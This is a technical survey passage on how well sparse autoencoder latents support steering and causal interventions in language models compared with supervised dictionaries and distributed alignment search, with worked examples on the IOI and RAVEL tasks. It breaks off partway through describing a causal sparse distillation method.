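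Other studies support the warning about choosing latents by their activity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest activation statistics was not the best option across several tasks and steering methods. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the measured effect of steering with the coefficients that such methods use to pick latents. For the latents with the largest coefficients, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, depending on the task, and 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the opposite sign from the effect. An attribution score, which estimates a latent's effect on the output, predicted the steering effect well.

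### Choosing latents with human labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their own questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They treated each latent as a classifier that predicted a tag if the latent was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored every combination of latent and tag with a version of the F1 score that heavily penalizes false positives, dropped rare tags and latents with a low output score, and kept the best 50 combinations per forum.

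On several forums, steering Gemma-2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Its overall score was still lower than prompting's, but it mostly matched prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. The output score mattered only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that latents chosen by how well their activity matched the tags steered well even without it.

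This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing latents by their activity did not improve steering. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the tags that some latent matched best. The tags were also easier concepts. Prompting improved too when it used the Stack Exchange tags, probably because a tag like "baseball" is a clearer prompt than many automatic descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen's method did not steer Llama-3.1 8B well with the public SAEs.

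They also raise doubts about the judge, which is a language model. In one case, a latent for Spain made the model write a code example with comments in Spanish, and the judge gave the concept a 0. A small trial with students suggested that people would rate some responses more generously than the judge does, but it found no clear sign that the judge's scores are biased toward one steering method.

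### The case for latents

Defenders of SAEs don't claim that latents beat a method trained for the purpose. Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs can compete with supervised methods without a dataset for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen regard prompting as a somewhat unfair baseline, because the model was trained to follow prompts. They call steering a kind of controlled damage that is less useful in production, but value it as a check on labels. If turning up a latent makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset used to label the latent.

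*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed use of latents in causal analysis. Its method estimates how much each latent contributes to a behavior, such as choosing the right verb form. Swapping thousands of latents one at a time would take too long, so the researchers use attribution patching, which approximates all the effects at once from the model's gradients. The latents with the largest effects become the nodes of a graph. Arad and colleagues also recommend selecting latents by their effect on the output, though the two papers share two authors, Mueller and Belinkov.

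Sparse autoencoder latents can be used to repair a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to detect gender instead of profession. A person can read through the latents the classifier relies on, pick out the ones about gender, and set them to zero. They can do this without collecting unbiased examples or knowing beforehand what the shortcut is. A probe or a DAS subspace can only remove a variable that the researcher has already named and labelled.

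The evidence for this use is harder to compare across dictionaries. SAEBench's Spurious Correlation Removal metric scores this repair, but it is one of the two metrics that Chanin advises against using to rank SAEs. That criticism doesn't show that removing latents fails in a particular case. A bigger weakness is that circuits built from SAE latents need an extra node for everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Karvonen notes that this error node is often among the most important contributors to the behavior, so a circuit of readable latents may leave out something crucial.

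### Dictionary or choice?

When the variable is known, most of the remaining deficit seems to come from the dictionary. SAEBench selects latents with a mask trained on the model's own answers, which leaves much less room for bad choices than a search by label. But the public SAE's score of 0.706 covers only a little over half of the distance from an inactive swap, at about 0.5, to the skyline of 0.87. The mask may miss some good latents because it gets less training than the skyline. However, shared attribute values put the true floor above 0.5, which makes the SAE's share of the distance smaller. Matryoshka, standard and end-to-end SAEs also get different scores under the same selection procedure, which suggests that the dictionary limits performance.

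In steering, the choice of latents and their labels accounts for more. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, the output filter closed about three quarters of the gap between Arad and colleagues' unfiltered SAE and ReFT-r1, and at layer 31 the gap was already very small. These figures cover only the concepts that survive the filter. When a concept is dropped because its latent has no useful effect, the dictionary may or may not contain a better one, and the filtered average doesn't show which. Finding out would require searching the whole dictionary for the latent that best promotes each of AxBench's 500 concepts, then averaging over all of them. Wu and colleagues instead searched for the latents that best detect each concept, and the other two studies dropped the concepts that did badly.

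## What do dictionaries built from known labels show about sparse autoencoders?

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does badly on a known variable, either its training missed a good dictionary or no good dictionary exists at that place in the model. Building a dictionary from known labels can help distinguish these cases. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. Its supervised feature dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute, computed from labelled prompts. Like an SAE's decoder, it rebuilds a whole activation as a sum of a few vectors. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is also a skyline, but it finds a subspace for one variable and doesn't try to account for the rest of the activation.

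### Computing the vectors

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the attributes are the subject (John), the indirect object (Mary) and the position, meaning whether the indirect object comes first or second. Makelov and colleagues took them from the earlier research on the task's attention heads. They then assumed that an activation is roughly the average activation plus one vector for each attribute:

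$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{IO}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{S}=\mathrm{S}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}=\mathrm{Pos}(p)}$$

With 216 possible names for each role and two positions, this takes 434 vectors at each place in the model. The simplest way to compute a vector is to average the activations of all prompts that share a value and subtract the overall average:

$$u_{A=v} = \frac{1}{|\{p : A(p)=v\}|}\sum_{p:\,A(p)=v} a(p) \;-\; \bar a$$

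To change an attribute, the researcher subtracts the old value's vector and adds the new one:

$$a' = a - u_{\mathrm{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\text{Mike}}$$

Here is an invented example with two numbers per activation and only two attributes.

| Prompt | Indirect object | Position | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | first | (4, 4) |
| 2 | Mary | second | (6, 2) |
| 3 | Mike | first | (0, 2) |
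| 4 | Mike | second | (2, 0) |

The overall average is (3, 2). The Mary prompts average (5, 3), so Mary's vector is (2, 1), and the Mike prompts average (1, 1), so Mike's is (−2, −1). Editing prompt 1 gives (4, 4) − (2, 1) + (−2, −1) = (0, 2), which is the activation for Mike in first position, so the edit changes only the name. If a differently worded prompt had the activation (4.3, 4.1), the edit would give (0.3, 2.1) and keep the (0.3, 0.1) difference from prompt 1.

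Averaging works here because names and positions vary independently. Suppose instead that Mary comes first in three quarters of her prompts and Mike comes second in three quarters of his. The vectors become (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and the same edit gives (1, 1), halfway between "Mike first" and "Mike second". Part of the position has leaked into the names. The alternative is to fit all the vectors together by least squares:

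$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{p}\Big\lVert a(p)-\bar a-\sum_{A}u_{A=A(p)}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

On the lopsided data, least squares recovers the correct difference of (4, 2) between Mary's vector and Mike's, and the edit works again. Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares in general but used averages for IOI because they could make the attributes independent there. Averages have the advantage that an attribute the model doesn't encode linearly does no harm, because its vectors shrink to zero as the data grows.

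### Three tests for a dictionary

Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts, at the inputs and outputs of 26 attention heads. They usually intervened on a whole group of heads with the same role, since changing one head often has little effect.

Their approximation test has two halves. For sufficiency, they replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and check how much of the logit difference survives. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction instead, so that the model receives the average activation plus whatever the dictionary failed to capture. If the dictionary captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing the activations with their average:

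$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{|L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{removed}}|}{|L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Each L is an average logit difference. GPT-2 small's clean value on this data is about 3.3. If substituting the average activation lowered it to 0.3 and removing the reconstruction lowered it to 0.6, the score would be 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.9.

The control test measures how well a dictionary can change one attribute with few edits. It uses a base prompt and a counterfactual prompt that differ only in that attribute. From the SAE latents active on the base prompt, the researcher may remove a set R, and from those active on the counterfactual prompt, add a set C, with at most k latents in total:

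$$\min_{R,\,C}\;\Big\lVert a_b-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i+\sum_{i\in C}\beta_i u_i-a_c\Big\rVert_2$$

Here α and β are the strengths of the latents on the two prompts. Checking every combination would take too long, so a greedy search picks the latents. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does with the real counterfactual activations. Because an edit could succeed by replacing nearly everything, the test also records what share of the reconstruction the removed latents contributed.

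The interpretability test checks whether the prompts that activate a latent match a description a person could give, such as "the indirect object is Mary". Descriptions can also combine a name with position or cover a group of up to ten names (30 for SAEs trained on general text). The F1 score measures the match by combining the share of the latent's active prompts that fit the description with the share of fitting prompts that activate the latent.

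In the 2024 version of the paper, the results were as follows.

| | Supervised dictionary | SAE trained on IOI prompts | SAE trained on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Close to the original activations | Clearly worse, but not disastrous | Worse again |
| Control | Over 80% agreement, replacing one vector | Can edit position and, slightly, the indirect object, with more changes | Often needs 32 or more latents |
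| Interpretability | Perfect by construction | Many latents with high F1 | Many latents with high F1, of similar kinds |

The control results for the subject provide little evidence because changing the subject rarely alters the prediction, so making no edit usually gives the same result as the correct edit. For SAEs trained on general text, successful edits often removed nearly everything the SAE had found in the activation.

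Since the supervised dictionary passes the interpretability test automatically, Makelov and colleagues gave it a harder one. An attention head determines which token to read from by comparing a query vector at the current token with key vectors at the earlier ones. The researchers split this comparison into contributions from pairs of dictionary vectors. Most were close to zero, and the large ones mostly matched what earlier research had found about the task. One new finding was that a head in layer 10 reduces its attention to both names and effectively relies on position to tell them apart.

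### Random directions as a baseline

To check whether the SAEs had learned useful directions, Makelov and colleagues trained another set on IOI prompts with the decoder frozen at its random starting values. These SAEs could learn when to use each random direction but could not change the directions themselves. They did much worse on the control test than ordinary SAEs trained on IOI prompts, so learning the directions had helped. But the frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on general text.

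That is a poor result for the general-text SAEs, but the comparison is uneven. The frozen SAEs were trained on the task's own prompts, and the general-text SAEs were weak. In some of them, up to 90% of the latents were dead or almost never active, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested random baselines on the more usual metrics. When reconstructions replaced the original activations, SAEs with a frozen decoder or encoder disturbed the language model's predictions only modestly more than fully trained ones. Classifiers that could use five latents did 3% to 8% worse with the frozen SAEs. A variant whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random start matched and sometimes beat fully trained standard SAEs on the prediction measures. A good score on these metrics is therefore weak evidence that an SAE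 has found meaningful directions. The control test is more informative, at least for SAEs trained on IOI prompts, because freezing the decoder made a clear difference there.

### Better-trained autoencoders

The same researchers soon revised their view of SAEs. In a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), they called their first way of choosing SAEs "unfair to SAEs". *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, a workshop paper, also describes the original evaluations as mostly exploratory. For the follow-up, they used newer training methods and considered 56 candidate SAEs at each location in the model, combining four sparsity penalties with 14 checkpoints. They also tried gated SAEs, which decide whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. With only two latents changed,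 the gated SAEs came close to the supervised vectors.

An update to the post added top-k SAEs limited to three active latents, the same number the supervised dictionary uses. These did better than gated SAEs in most cases, even though the researchers used only the last checkpoint and did not tune the number of latents.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), the conference version of the paper, has the same title but a different main conclusion. The 2024 abstract describes SAEs as less successful than supervised features at controlling the model, while the 2025 abstract describes gated and top-k SAEs as competitive. The newer SAEs did better when the search could pick any active latents than when it had to pick those with the highest F1 score for the attribute, so the latents that were easy to label were not always the most useful ones to change.

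The training and tuning of these SAEs relied heavily on knowledge of the task. They were trained only on IOI prompts, in which little varies except the names, their order and a few other words. In the follow-up, the researchers picked the penalty and checkpoint whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations, a choice that requires the same kind of labelled pairs as the test. The limit of three latents for the top-k SAEs also came from knowing that the task has three attributes. So the result shows that an SAE can represent the task almost as well as the supervised dictionary, but not that an SAE trained on general text will.

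The conference version includes one test of newer SAEs trained on general text. It used a small model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The prompts described a child who loved an animal and a sport, and ended with "So Anna really loved both", with varying names. Supervised vectors could change either the animal or the sport without changing the other. Top-k SAEs trained on the same kind of stories as the model did not match the supervised vectors, even with eight latents changed. By contrast, on a task about the start and end years of an event, an ordinary SAE trained on the task's own prompts reached 90% agreement with only two latents changed, compared with 38% for no edit.

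### Feature occlusion

Feature occlusion happens when an SAE learns latents for one attribute and misses another in the same activation, although the model uses both. Makelov and colleagues found it in the query vector of the layer 10 head described above. Removing either name from this vector changes the logit difference by about 0.5. They trained SAEs with a wide range of settings and counted the names that had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5. The table shows the results for the sparsity penalty that worked best.

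| Latents in the SAE | Indirect object names found | Subject names found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

The supervised dictionary offered a clue. At this location, the vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer than those for the subject. To test whether length matters, Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect object's contribution in every activation before training:

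$$a_\alpha(p) = a(p) - \alpha\,u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{IO}(p)}$$

Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and setting α = 1 removes the indirect object's vector. As α rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer indirect object names and steadily more subject names, even though the information about the subject had been present throughout. Occlusion also appeared in artificial activations made by adding two random vectors of slightly different typical lengths, although it faded when latents with lower F1 scores were accepted.

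A simplified calculation shows why a small difference in length could matter so much. Suppose a latent points exactly along a vector of length m and has strength f. The training loss for that vector is (m − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = m − λ/2. At that strength, the latent reduces the loss by (m − λ/2)² compared with leaving it off. With λ = 2, the reduction is 4 for a vector of length 3 and 2.25 for one of length 2.5. The second vector is 17% shorter but its reduction is 44% smaller, so an SAE that can't represent everything cleanly would favor the longer one. The loss doesn't measure how much either vector matters to the model's answer.

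### Over-splitting

Over-splitting is the opposite problem, in which an SAE uses many latents for a single attribute. Position has only two values, so two latents should be enough, but the SAEs at the same location used ten or more. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with the same position. The groups hardly overlapped, and Makelov and colleagues could find no meaning in them.

Overfitting doesn't fully explain this, because SAEs trained with different random seeds or on different data found similar position latents more often than chance. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a toy case in which 100-dimensional activations form two clouds, centered on opposite sides of the origin at distance 2 from it. One latent per cloud would describe the data best for a human reader. Yet an SAE with 1,000 latents, placed by a simple random recipe, had a lower loss than this at every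 penalty they tried, even in the limit of unlimited data. This is probably because the random scatter around each center has a typical length of 10, five times the center's distance from the origin. Lowering the loss therefore mostly means reconstructing the scatter, and extra latents help with that.

The follow-up post found signs of the same thing in the better-trained SAEs. Their latents for the indirect object pointed in much the same directions as the supervised vectors, but their latents for position did not. This makes position harder to edit, because different prompts require changing different latents.

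### SAGE

The method has two practical limits. It relies on earlier research to identify the heads that matter, and it needs a separate SAE for every head input and output that it tests. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tried to remove both so that researchers could test public SAEs on larger models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take 250 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, and use attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut described earlier, to estimate how much each connection between attention heads matters for that attribute.
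2. Keep the connections with the largest estimates and check them by replacing the activations involved with their average.
3. Compute a supervised dictionary for the selected heads' outputs from 10,000 prompts, using least squares.
4. Run the approximation and control tests on this dictionary and on the SAEs.

Venhoff and colleagues use residual-stream SAEs to avoid training one for every head. A good residual-stream SAE should contain the directions in which each head writes. From the latents active on the full stream, they keep those that align with the head's output at least as well as the average active latent does, then fit new strengths so that these latents reconstruct the head's output.

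On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the supervised dictionary had sufficiency and necessity scores above 0.95, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. Public SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse on both tests, and even 16 edits to the subject or the order of the names had little effect.

Venhoff and colleagues then tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B on an induction task, in which the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on sufficiency and necessity and over 80% on edits. In Gemma-2 2B, the clearest results came from one group of connections that affects the name the model should predict. There, no prediction was correct without an edit, and 16 edits made 40% to 50% correct. With two edits, a public SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded on about 25% of prompts, compared with about 5% for one with 16,000.

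SAGE shows that supervised dictionaries work without prior knowledge of the relevant heads, on two tasks with rigid templates. Its results for the SAEs are less conclusive. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream, but the test applies them to one head's output through an extra selection and fitting step, so a low score could come from either this step or the dictionary. The paper's claim that SAGE scales to frontier models also goes beyond its evidence, since Gemma-2 2B was small by 2024 standards.

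### Are the attributes the model's own?

People chose the subject, the indirect object and the position as attributes, but the model may divide the task differently. If it does, the tests could penalize an SAE for finding the units the model actually uses. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

A dictionary built from known labels can fail if its attributes are poorly chosen. One with an attribute each for the first, second and third name in the sentence approximated the model poorly. Another had separate vectors for each name in each position, such as "Mary as indirect object, first". It could express more than the original dictionary, but its reconstructions were almost the same and its vectors largely reproduced the original ones. The original dictionary's three attributes therefore fit the model's computation on these prompts, though some untested set might fit equally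 well.

They also designed the control test not to depend on what any latent means. For example, an SAE might represent a name as a latent for its usual gender plus a smaller latent for the particular name. Neither latent would match a supervised vector, but changing Mary to Mike would require removing only two latents and adding two. The search may also use different latents for different prompts, so a name can be spread over several latents that are active in different contexts. Some SAEs divided names in unexpected ways. One latent was active for 23 names, mostly starting with E, such as Emily and Ethan, and on ordinary web text it was active just before words starting with E.

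The test still depends on the attributes in two ways. Each counterfactual prompt changes one chosen attribute, so the test measures only whether an SAE can make those changes with few latents. The conference version lists this as a limitation. The limit on the number of latents also favors dictionaries with one vector per value. The gender-based SAE would fail if the limit were two latent changes and might pass if it were four. An SAE with a separate latent for each full combination of subject, indirect object and position could pass by replacing one latent, without separating the attributes. The measure of how much an edit removes is meant to detect such cases. The sufficiency and necessity scores for an SAE don't depend on the attributes, and SAEs trained on general text also did poorly on those scores in the 2024 results.

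## Why do supervised subspaces usually beat sparse dictionaries?

Mueller and colleagues report that on MIB's version of RAVEL, distributed alignment search (DAS) beats a mask over sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents by 8 to 11 points, averaged over layers. A mask over plain neurons scores in between, trailing DAS by about two thirds of that gap. Neurons have no reconstruction error and no dictionary that could be badly organized, so most of DAS's lead over SAEs may come from training its coordinates on the variable. But a dictionary is meant to provide better axes than the neurons, so a good explanation should cover why SAE latents fail to beat neurons as well as why they lose to DAS.

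### Training on what the test measures

DAS is trained on a smooth version of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the metric used to test it on different prompts. An SAE's loss contains only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, neither of which refers to the causal variable. Mueller and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that DAS scores higher.

A mask over SAE latents trains on the same loss as DAS, but it can only include or exclude each latent. DAS can turn its subspace in any direction, and for RAVEL in Gemma-2 2B it adjusts 288 vectors of 2,304 numbers each, 663,552 numbers in all.

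The adversarial probe's results support this explanation. Its subspace is exactly invertible, so it avoids the faults specific to SAEs. Yet in the original RAVEL it scored about the same as the SAE on unseen entities and only four points higher on unseen templates. It trailed DAS by more than six points on both.

Researchers have also tried to move the SAE's objective closer to the model's behavior. Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end to end sparse dictionary learning* describes SAEs whose loss penalizes changes to the model's output. Ordinary SAEs had more tightly clustered latents than these end-to-end SAEs, which suggests that ordinary SAEs split features more. But end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds did not reliably find the same directions unless the loss also covered later layers' activations. Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs scored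 lower on RAVEL than ordinary ones.

A sparse dictionary can preserve a model's output perfectly without separating any attributes. If one latent carries both a city's country and its language, the model still receives both and answers correctly. The information needed to separate them comes from pairs of prompts in which one attribute should change and the other should stay the same, and only supervised methods like multi-task DAS (MDAS) train their coordinates on such pairs.

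### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE can also lose the variable altogether. Suppose the model reads the continent from one direction, where −1 means Europe and +1 means Asia, and the SAE reproduces a share r of the value. If a researcher swaps every latent and adds the base input's reconstruction error back, the result is

$$r \cdot (+1) + (1-r)\cdot(-1) = 2r - 1$$

With r = 0.8 the result is 0.6, and the model answers "Asia". With r = 0.4 it is −0.2, and the model still answers "Europe", whichever latents the mask selects. An SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still have a low r for one variable. If it explains 85% of the variance, its reconstruction could completely omit a variable that accounts for 1%.

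Reconstruction error clearly contributed in GPT-2 small, where Chaudhary and Geiger found that reconstruction alone made the model lose facts about cities. It explains less of the result in Llama2-7B. Huang and colleagues left out the reconstruction error, so every swap sent a rebuilt activation into the model. When they swapped the latents they had chosen for longitude, the other five attributes of unseen cities stayed correct 93% of the time. Reconstruction alone therefore probably made no more than about 7% of the answers wrong, and the rebuilt activation must have contained most of the attributes. Yet swapping the chosen latents usually failed to transfer the target attribute: the Cause score for city attributes averaged only 24% for the SAE, compared with 73% for DAS.

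Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly concludes that reconstruction quality does not determine which linear readouts (classifiers trained on activations) still work after being refit on the compressed activations. Preserving a readout also does not necessarily mean learning cleaner concepts. In one matched pair of SAEs for a Pythia model, probes limited to a few latents did not improve.

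*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance in activations without finding the true features. The experiment used artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. It trained four SAE designs on them, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, an ordinary top-k SAE, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

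### Latents that merge attributes

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for a city's continent and the second for its language. The two attributes lie along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the dictionary has a single latent at 45 degrees between them, along (0.71, 0.71). If the counterfactual activation differs from the base by p in the first number and by q in the second, the latent's value changes by (p + q)/√2. Writing this change back along the latent's direction moves the activation by

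$$\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2},\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=\left(\frac{p+q}{2},\frac{p+q}{2}\right)$$

Both attributes always move by the same amount, the average of the two differences. The table shows the results for a base activation of (5, 5), with the continent as the target and the reconstruction error added back.

| Counterfactual activation | Difference from the base | After swapping the merged latent | After swapping along (1, 0) |
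|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | Continent only | (7, 7) | (9, 5) |
| (5, 9) | Language only | (7, 7) | (5, 5) |
| (9, 9) | Both, in the same direction | (9, 9) | (9, 5) |
| (9, 1) | Both, in opposite directions | (5, 5) | (9, 5) |

In the first row, the continent moves only half as far as it should, and the language moves by the same amount although the two cities share a language. In the third row, the merged latent changes the continent completely, so it would pass a test of Cause alone, but it also changes the language. In the last row, the two differences cancel, so neither the continent nor the language moves.

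A latent tilted slightly away from its target attribute's direction should damage Iso before it damages Cause. If the latent lies at an angle θ from the continent direction and only the continent differs, by a distance p, the continent moves by p cos²θ and the language by p sin θ cos θ. At 20 degrees, the continent moves by 88% of p, but the language also moves by 32% of p.

A mask can't fix this. Suppose the dictionary has a second latent along (0.71, −0.71). Swapping both latents moves the whole activation, continent and language together, and swapping either one alone moves both attributes by equal amounts, so no mask changes only the continent. DAS can find the (1, 0) direction because it can rotate within the plane. Neurons would have the same problem if the attributes did not line up with them.

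The sparsity penalty is one reason an SAE might learn a single latent for two attributes that nearly always occur together. If both attributes are present with strength 1, two separate latents add 2 to the penalty, while one merged latent adds only 1.41 and gives the same reconstruction.

Squared error can cause blending too. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. In one case, a single latent has to cover a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only with its parent, as "France" occurs only with "Europe". The loss has one minimum, which lies between the parent's direction and the sum of the two. If the child is present in a share s of the parent's appearances, and both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, the best angle is given by

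$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2s}{1-s}$$

If a fifth of all mentions of Europe concern France, the "Europe" latent tilts about 13 degrees towards France. In the paper's experiments on features that tend not to occur together, a heavier sparsity penalty did not prevent blending, but an SAE with enough latents for every feature learned them correctly. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so it is unclear whether 65,000 latents are enough.

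The best evidence of merging on RAVEL comes from the country attribute. On unseen cities, swapping the SAE latents that Huang and colleagues chose for country changed it 70% of the time, compared with 66% for MDAS. But the other attributes stayed correct only 40% of the time, compared with 83% for MDAS. Reconstruction can't be the main cause, because the longitude result used the same kind of autoencoder on the same cities. The attributes can't all be inseparable in the model, because MDAS kept most of them apart. Other latents might have done better, though, because a classifier chose these without testing any swaps.

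In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found a possible sign of the same problem in a production SAE. Across three separate batches, a handful of latents were repeatedly the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. These latents might represent mixtures, but the dictionary could also lack latents for many of the concepts, in which case their nearest matches would be arbitrary.

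### Latents that split an attribute

An SAE can also spread one attribute over many latents, as it did with the position of the names in the indirect object task. This matters a lot when a researcher may change only a few latents, but less with a mask, which can select as many as necessary.

Splitting could still hurt a mask on new inputs. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for "in France", only separate ones for groups of French cities. If a latent is inactive for every city in the training data, swapping it changes nothing during training, so training provides no signal about whether the mask should include it. The mask could then work on the training cities and fail on others.

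The original RAVEL results don't fit this account. The SAE did slightly worse with the same entities but new prompt templates than it did with new entities. If it had failed mainly because its latents were tied to particular entities, it should have done better when the entities stayed the same.

### Variables that need several dimensions

The cities in RAVEL span six continents, 158 countries and 317 longitudes. The average activations for v different values can occupy up to v − 1 dimensions, which is 5 for continent and 157 for country. DAS uses a block of dimensions for each variable, while each sparse dictionary latent has only one direction.

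For a category like country, this need not be a problem, because an SAE could have one latent per country, with only one active at a time. Continuous quantities are harder. Suppose a model arranged longitudes around a circle. If only one latent may be active, it takes 32 evenly spaced latents to reconstruct every point on the circle to within 10%. For points on a sphere, it takes at least about 400, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Four latents, one in each direction along two axes, can reconstruct the circle exactly with two active at a time. But between the axes, the two active latents increase the sparsity penalty by up to 41% compared with a single latent pointing straight at the activation, so the penalty favors adding latents.

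There is good evidence that activations contain information that does not suit sparse coding. Some SAE latents are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) removed the subspace these latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned virtually no dense latents. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream rather than an accident of training. Many come in opposite pairs that each reconstruct a single direction, and some track position in the text. Deng, Jin and colleagues suggest in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* that activations have a low-rank dense part that matters to the model. They added a small linear bottleneck next to the SAE so that the dictionary doesn't have to represent this part.

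Neither paper shows that a benchmark variable lies in the dense part. The position variable in the multiple-choice task is a candidate, because Shafran and colleagues' mixture model found it only when the mask could select directions within a region as well as region centers. However, the number of dimensions a variable might need does not seem to be the main reason SAEs fall behind DAS. At the best layer in Gemma-2, DAS beat SAE latents by 28 points on position, which has four values, but by only 11 points on country, which has 158. This comparison is imperfect because DAS itself does poorly on country.

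### What the training text contains

An SAE lowers its reconstruction loss most by representing features that occur often. In a second version of the artificial experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the rarest true features occurred in about three in a million activations and the most frequent in about six in a hundred. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. If multiple-choice questions or two-digit sums are rare in an SAE's training text, the SAE may have no latents for the variables specific to them.

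Training an SAE on text about the right subject is not enough, however. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on sentences that mention the entities themselves, but the SAEs still scored below a swap with no effect. The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on prompts for the indirect object task did come close to the supervised vectors.

The difference may come from what varies between examples. In the indirect object prompts, the task's variables account for much of the variance that the SAE has to reconstruct. Wikipedia sentences about Paris also vary in topic, grammar and position in the text, and the SAE has to use some of its limited latents on these. The language models and the SAEs' design and tuning also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the text.

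### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Huang and colleagues connect the poor results of PCA and SAEs to an earlier finding that disentangled representations are hard to learn without supervision. They cite *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), which studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a dataset, such as an object's shape and position in an image.

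Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z with a probability density. It proves that there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.
- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.

Data generated from z could therefore equally well have come from f(z). In the simplest case, z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees, as in the merging example, gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. A method that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes the rotated pair together, and we can't tell from the data which pair is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite unlabeled data would not help, whereas with infinite labeled data, even a nearest-neighbor classifier would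 be enough.

The theorem rules out a method that works on arbitrary data without assumptions, but as Locatello and colleagues note, a method could still succeed on data with a particular structure. SAEs are based on the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions and that few features are active at once. If z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and rarely active together, most activations lie on one of two lines. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each non-zero activation on these lines two non-zero coordinates instead of one, so a sparsity penalty can identify the right axes. For linear mixtures, a classical result shows that independent factors can be recovered if they are not normally distributed.

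RAVEL's attributes fit these assumptions badly. Every city has a continent, a country and a language, so sparsity can separate them only if their values occur in many different combinations. French occurs with both Europe and Africa, which should help separate language from continent, but France occurs only with Europe. The theorem explains why an SAE needs the right assumptions, but it doesn't show that SAEs must lose to DAS, or by how much. The top-k SAE's near-perfect recovery on artificial data shows how much the assumptions matter, since the other three designs had the same data and number of latents.

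Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty, and Makelov and colleagues relied on labelled pairs of prompts to choose among their candidate SAEs.

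### Can a few latents reproduce a DAS subspace?

All of these explanations leave open whether a given SAE contains a particular variable. A 2026 study, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, tests this directly with a method called causal sparse distillation:

1. Train a DAS-style subspace for the variable, the "teacher", and continue only if swapping it works.
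2. Take an existing SAE for the same place in the model and keep it fixed.
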